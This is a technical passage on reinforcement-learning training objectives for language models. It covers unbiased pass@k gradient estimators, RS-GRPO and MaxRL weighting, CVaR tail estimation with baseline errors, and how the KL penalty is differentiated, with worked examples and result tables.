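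The positive weights on wrong answers cancel on average. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) confirms that this estimator follows the pass@k gradient on average, and notes that it differs from a plain reweighting of correct responses only in finite samples. For their language-model training, Walder and Karkhanis used a version with a baseline, which compares the best reward in each subset of k responses with the best reward after leaving one out. With right-or-wrong rewards, this version gives wrong responses no weight and gives each correct response a weight of k/N times the chance that k − 1 randomly chosen other responses are all wrong.

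These weights are never negative. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) argues that the estimators of Walder and Karkhanis can overestimate advantages, and proposes an estimator whose advantages average to zero. The difference may matter in practice, since Jiang and colleagues saw entropy collapse with a pass@k method whose advantages are never negative.

It is simpler to put the observed pass rate m/N into the formula for the weight, k(1 − p)^(k−1), but *RSPO* (2025) points out that this plug-in estimate is biased. For N = 8, k = 4 and p = 0.1, the factor (1 − p)³ is 0.73, but its plug-in estimate for a correct response averages only 0.51. At p = 0.9, the estimate is about four times too large, although both numbers are close to zero. The plug-in version shifts weight from hard prompts to easy ones, the opposite of what pass@k training is meant to do.

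An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. Walder and Karkhanis trained on 16 responses per prompt with different values of k, and compared their method with an earlier one by Tang and co-authors that requires k = N. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 on held-out problems, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Training target | Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Gemma 2 9B, programming | Llama 3.1 8B, programming |
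|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2 / 42.6 | 51.2 / 56.8 | 37.7 / 61.0 | 67.4 / 72.8 |
| k = 4 | 21.3 / 47.1 | 49.2 / 59.3 | 36.5 / 69.5 | 64.3 / 77.8 |
| k = 8 | 20.7 / 48.4 | 48.6 / 61.9 | 35.8 / 71.9 | 63.6 / 79.3 |
| k = 16 (Tang and co-authors) | 19.5 / 44.8 | 48.2 / 58.6 | 34.4 / 66.4 | 62.8 / 75.5 |

Training for pass@16 produced a lower pass@16 than training for pass@8 in every column. Walder and Karkhanis presume noise is the reason. A group of 16 contains 12,870 subsets of eight to average over, but only one subset of 16.

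On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that models could hardly solve after ordinary training, training with k = 8 raised even pass@1, from 2% to 27% for Gemma and from 3% to 30% for Llama. Exploration is probably the reason, since the model found at least one solution to far more of the training puzzles.

### Which weights a fixed group can estimate

Pass@k belongs to a small class of criteria that allow unbiased estimates. Consider any update of the form f(m) Σ r_i g_i, where the coefficient f depends only on how many responses were correct. If response i is correct, the number of correct responses among the other N − 1 has a binomial distribution. The average update is therefore w(p)∇p, with

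w(p) = N Σ_j f(j + 1) C(N − 1, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N−1−j)

where j runs from 0 to N − 1. This is a polynomial in p of degree at most N − 1, whatever f is. Adding coefficients for the wrong responses only adds another polynomial of the same kind. Conversely, any polynomial of degree at most N − 1 can take this form, so some choice of f achieves it. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, states the first half as a theorem. For values instead of gradients, Walder and Karkhanis cite Kolmogorov's theorem of 1950, which allows degree N and implies that pass@k needs at least k samples.

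The mean has a constant weight, a variance penalty has a weight of degree 1 in p, and pass@k has a weight of degree k − 1. These weights are polynomials, so all three objectives can be optimized without bias given enough responses per prompt. The maximum-likelihood weight, 1/p, and GRPO's weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)), are not polynomials, because they grow without limit near p = 0. The entropic weight is bounded for finite λ, but it has p in its denominator, so it isn't a polynomial either.

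The logarithm in the entropic criterion gives hard prompts their extra weight, but it also makes the estimate biased. Without it, the criterion would be E[exp(λr)], and the average of exp(λr) over any group of responses would estimate it without bias. But for rewards of 0 or 1, this expectation equals 1 + p(e^λ − 1), where p is the probability of a correct response. This is linear in p, so training on it would be ordinary training with a different step size.

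The limit assumes that N is fixed in advance. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proves that ∇ log p is the average of ∇ log π over correct responses alone. If a program samples until it gets a correct response, ∇ log π for that response is therefore an unbiased estimate of ∇ log p, the gradient with weight 1/p. This takes 100 responses on average at p = 0.01, and the sampling never ends on a prompt the model can't solve.

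### RS-GRPO at large λ

RS-GRPO replaces the true average of exp(λr) with the average over N responses. With right-or-wrong rewards and m ≥ 1, λ times its advantage approaches N/m − 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one as λ grows. If no response is correct, every advantage is zero. The update, multiplied by λ, therefore approaches

(1/m) Σ r_i g_i − (1/N) Σ g_i if m ≥ 1, and 0 if m = 0

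The first term is the average of g over the correct responses. When at least one response is correct, the term's expected value is exactly ∇ log p, the intended gradient at large λ. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so on average the first term is that fraction of the intended gradient.

The second term would average to zero if it applied to every group. Because the program omits it when m = 0, it leaves a remainder of −(1 − p)^(N−1) ∇p. Adding the two parts gives

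((1 − (1 − p)^(N−1))/p) ∇p

At p = 0.01 and N = 16, the first term alone would average 15% of the target, and the full update averages 14%.

This limit is identical to the practical MaxRL algorithm, which also skips groups with no correct response. Tajwar and co-authors show that its average is the gradient of

−Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} (1 − p)^k/k

the series for log p cut off after N − 1 terms. The estimator that RS-GRPO approaches by accident is therefore one that MaxRL uses on purpose. It is a biased estimate of the gradient of log p and an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the shortened series. More responses bring the objective itself closer to log p, besides reducing the noise.

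The next table compares the average weight with the intended one for N = 16. The GRPO row is for the original version.

| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, group mean as baseline | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| RS-GRPO, λ = 2 | 69% | 82% | 97% |
| GRPO | 37% | 85% | 97% |
| RS-GRPO, very large λ | 14% | 79% | 100% |

For each prompt the average update still points along ∇p, so the bias affects only how much weight prompts get relative to one another. A weight of 1/p should give a prompt with p = 0.01 ten times the weight of one with p = 0.1, but with 16 responses the ratio is only about 1.8. The prompt with p = 0.01 would need about 230 responses to get 90% of its intended weight. The distortion is much milder at λ = 2, the value Jiang and colleagues used for their main results.

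Tajwar and co-authors tested the effect of N on image classification, where the usual cross-entropy loss gives exact maximum likelihood. They gave the classifier a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed the exact method, while an ordinary policy gradient made little progress from its low starting accuracy. In a maze task, MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than one of the risk-neutral baselines did with 128. The image test supports the claim about the shortened series most directly, because it compares MaxRL with the series' limit, exact maximum likelihood.

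The shortened series need not be the best objective, though. Zheng extends it to a family of objectives that approximate the weight p^(−γ), with an exactly unbiased estimator for every γ ≥ 0. The estimator averages g over the correct responses and multiplies the result by a factor that depends on m. For a group of 16 with one correct response, the factor is 1/16 at γ = 0 (ordinary training), 1 at γ = 1 (MaxRL) and 8.5 at γ = 2. The noise in the update grows with the square of this factor, so a large γ makes training depend heavily on single lucky answers. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, the noise and how close the objective is to log p, and gives conditions under which a value slightly below 1 beats MaxRL. The argument is theoretical and includes no training runs.

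For graded rewards, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each pass@k in the series with the expected best reward among k responses. The same approach works because Walder and Karkhanis also give an unbiased estimator for that quantity.

### Tails smaller than one response

Lower tails are harder to estimate from a small group. With N = 8 and α = 0.1, a group contains on average 0.8 responses from the worst tenth, and 43% of groups contain none. With these values, the plug-in CVaR is the lowest reward in the group. If rewards are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the lowest of eight averages −1.42, while the true CVaR is −1.76. The gradient estimate is even worse, because it is always zero when αN is at most 1.

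One way to avoid this bias is to maximize the expected worst reward among k responses. Reversing the signs of the rewards turns the estimator for the best of k into one for the worst of k, which is unbiased whenever the group size N is at least k. For k = 2, this objective is the mean minus the Gini deviation. But a small group still limits how far into the tail this objective can focus. CVaR at 0.1 averages over quantile levels from 0 to 0.1, with a midpoint of 0.05. The lowest of k responses has an average quantile level of 1/(k + 1), so matching that midpoint takes k = 19 and a group of at least 19 responses.

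Pooling responses across prompts, as Chaudhary and colleagues do in RA-RLHF, provides a larger sample. A batch of 128 prompts with eight responses each has about 102 responses in its worst tenth. But the pooled tail measures a different risk from the tail of each prompt's own responses. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a reward of 5 in 95% of responses and 0 in the rest, and the other half always give −1. The pooled tail then consists entirely of −1s, so the occasional failures on easy prompts don't affect training, although they lower each easy prompt's CVaR from 5 to 2.5.

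The threshold network of Liu and colleagues keeps the risk separate for each prompt while sharing information across prompts. With B prompts and N responses to each, they give an estimation error of order 1/(BN) + 1/B, so sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the first term. The method depends on accurate thresholds, but a wrong threshold η does limited harm because the update still follows the gradient of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula at that η, and the formula's value there is a lower bound on CVaR.

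### The wrong baseline in the tail

A worse error occurs when a program selects responses with one number and subtracts another. The correct CVaR gradient uses the α-quantile q for both. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, show that this formula also holds for discrete rewards and that q has a specific role. In the adversarial form of CVaR, it is the price attached to the constraint that the adversary's probabilities sum to 1. If a program subtracts b instead, its average update is

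(1/α) E[1{r ≤ q}(r − b) ∇ log π] = ∇CVaR_α + ((q − b)/α) ∇P(r ≤ q)

where the last gradient holds q fixed. When b is below q, the extra term makes the tail more likely.

This can easily happen, because subtracting the average reward of the selected responses seems natural, and that average is never above q. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 10 and probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and α = 0.5. The quantile is 1, so the program selects the first two responses, whose average reward is 0.83. The correct weights, before dividing by α, are −1 and 0, but subtracting the average gives −0.83 and +0.17. For a policy with one adjustable parameter per response, the correct update raises the probability of the best response by 1.6% per unit of step size. The incorrect update lowers it by 6.7%, because it reinforces the response with reward 1 and never selects the one with reward 10.

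The gradient formula that Chaudhary and colleagues give subtracts the quantile of the batch, but in RA-RLHF the PPO critic supplies the baseline. If the critic learns only from the kept responses, it will tend to predict their average and introduce this error. The effect should be small on the hardest prompts, where every response falls in the tail, because the probability of the tail stays at 1 and the extra term vanishes. The error can affect prompts with responses on both sides of the threshold more.

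### The derivative of the KL penalty

The regularized reward G = r − β log(π/π_ref) creates a further difficulty, because changing the policy changes the rewards themselves. Differentiating its mean gives

∇E[G] = E[G ∇ log π] − β E[∇ log π]

The last average is zero, so risk-neutral programs can treat G as a fixed number. A tail average doesn't allow this, since ∇ log π need not average to zero over the tail alone. In their first theorem, Liu and colleagues include the missing part, −(β/α)1{G ≤ η} ∇ log π. Combined with the rest of the gradient, it gives each tail response the weight

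(G − (η + β))/α

So for regularized rewards, the correct baseline in the tail is η + β. Leaving out the derivative has the same effect as using η, which is too low by β, and again adds a term that makes the tail more likely.

The size of this error depends on how β compares with the spread of G. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, if the policy equals the reference policy and β = 1, α = 0.5 and η = 0.5, only the response with reward 0 is in the tail. Its correct weight is −3, but without the derivative it is −1. Near the ordinary optimum, where all regularized rewards are almost equal, G − η is close to zero and the omitted part is nearly the whole gradient.

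For the entropic criterion applied to G, the correct gradient is the usual gradient multiplied by 1 − βλ. A risk-averse program that omits this factor takes steps that are too small but point in the right direction. At λ = 1/β the correct gradient is zero, and for larger λ its sign reverses, so a program without the factor would move in the opposite direction to the correct one. Keeping the penalty outside the risk measure avoids the problem.

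Differentiating a sampled estimate of the KL divergence can give the wrong gradient for the KL penalty. Let ℓ be log(π/π_ref) for a response sampled from π. The average of ℓ is the KL divergence, but the derivative of ℓ is ∇ log π, which averages to zero. Using ℓ as a loss therefore applies no penalty on average. The derivative of ½ℓ² is ℓ ∇ log π, which averages to the correct gradient, even though ½ℓ² is a biased estimate of the divergence.

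A third choice, e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ, is never negative and has the right average, but its derivative averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the trained policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the average pull back towards the reference policy is about 11 times as strong as intended. Most of that pull comes from the response with probability 0.01, which is missing from 92% of groups of eight responses.
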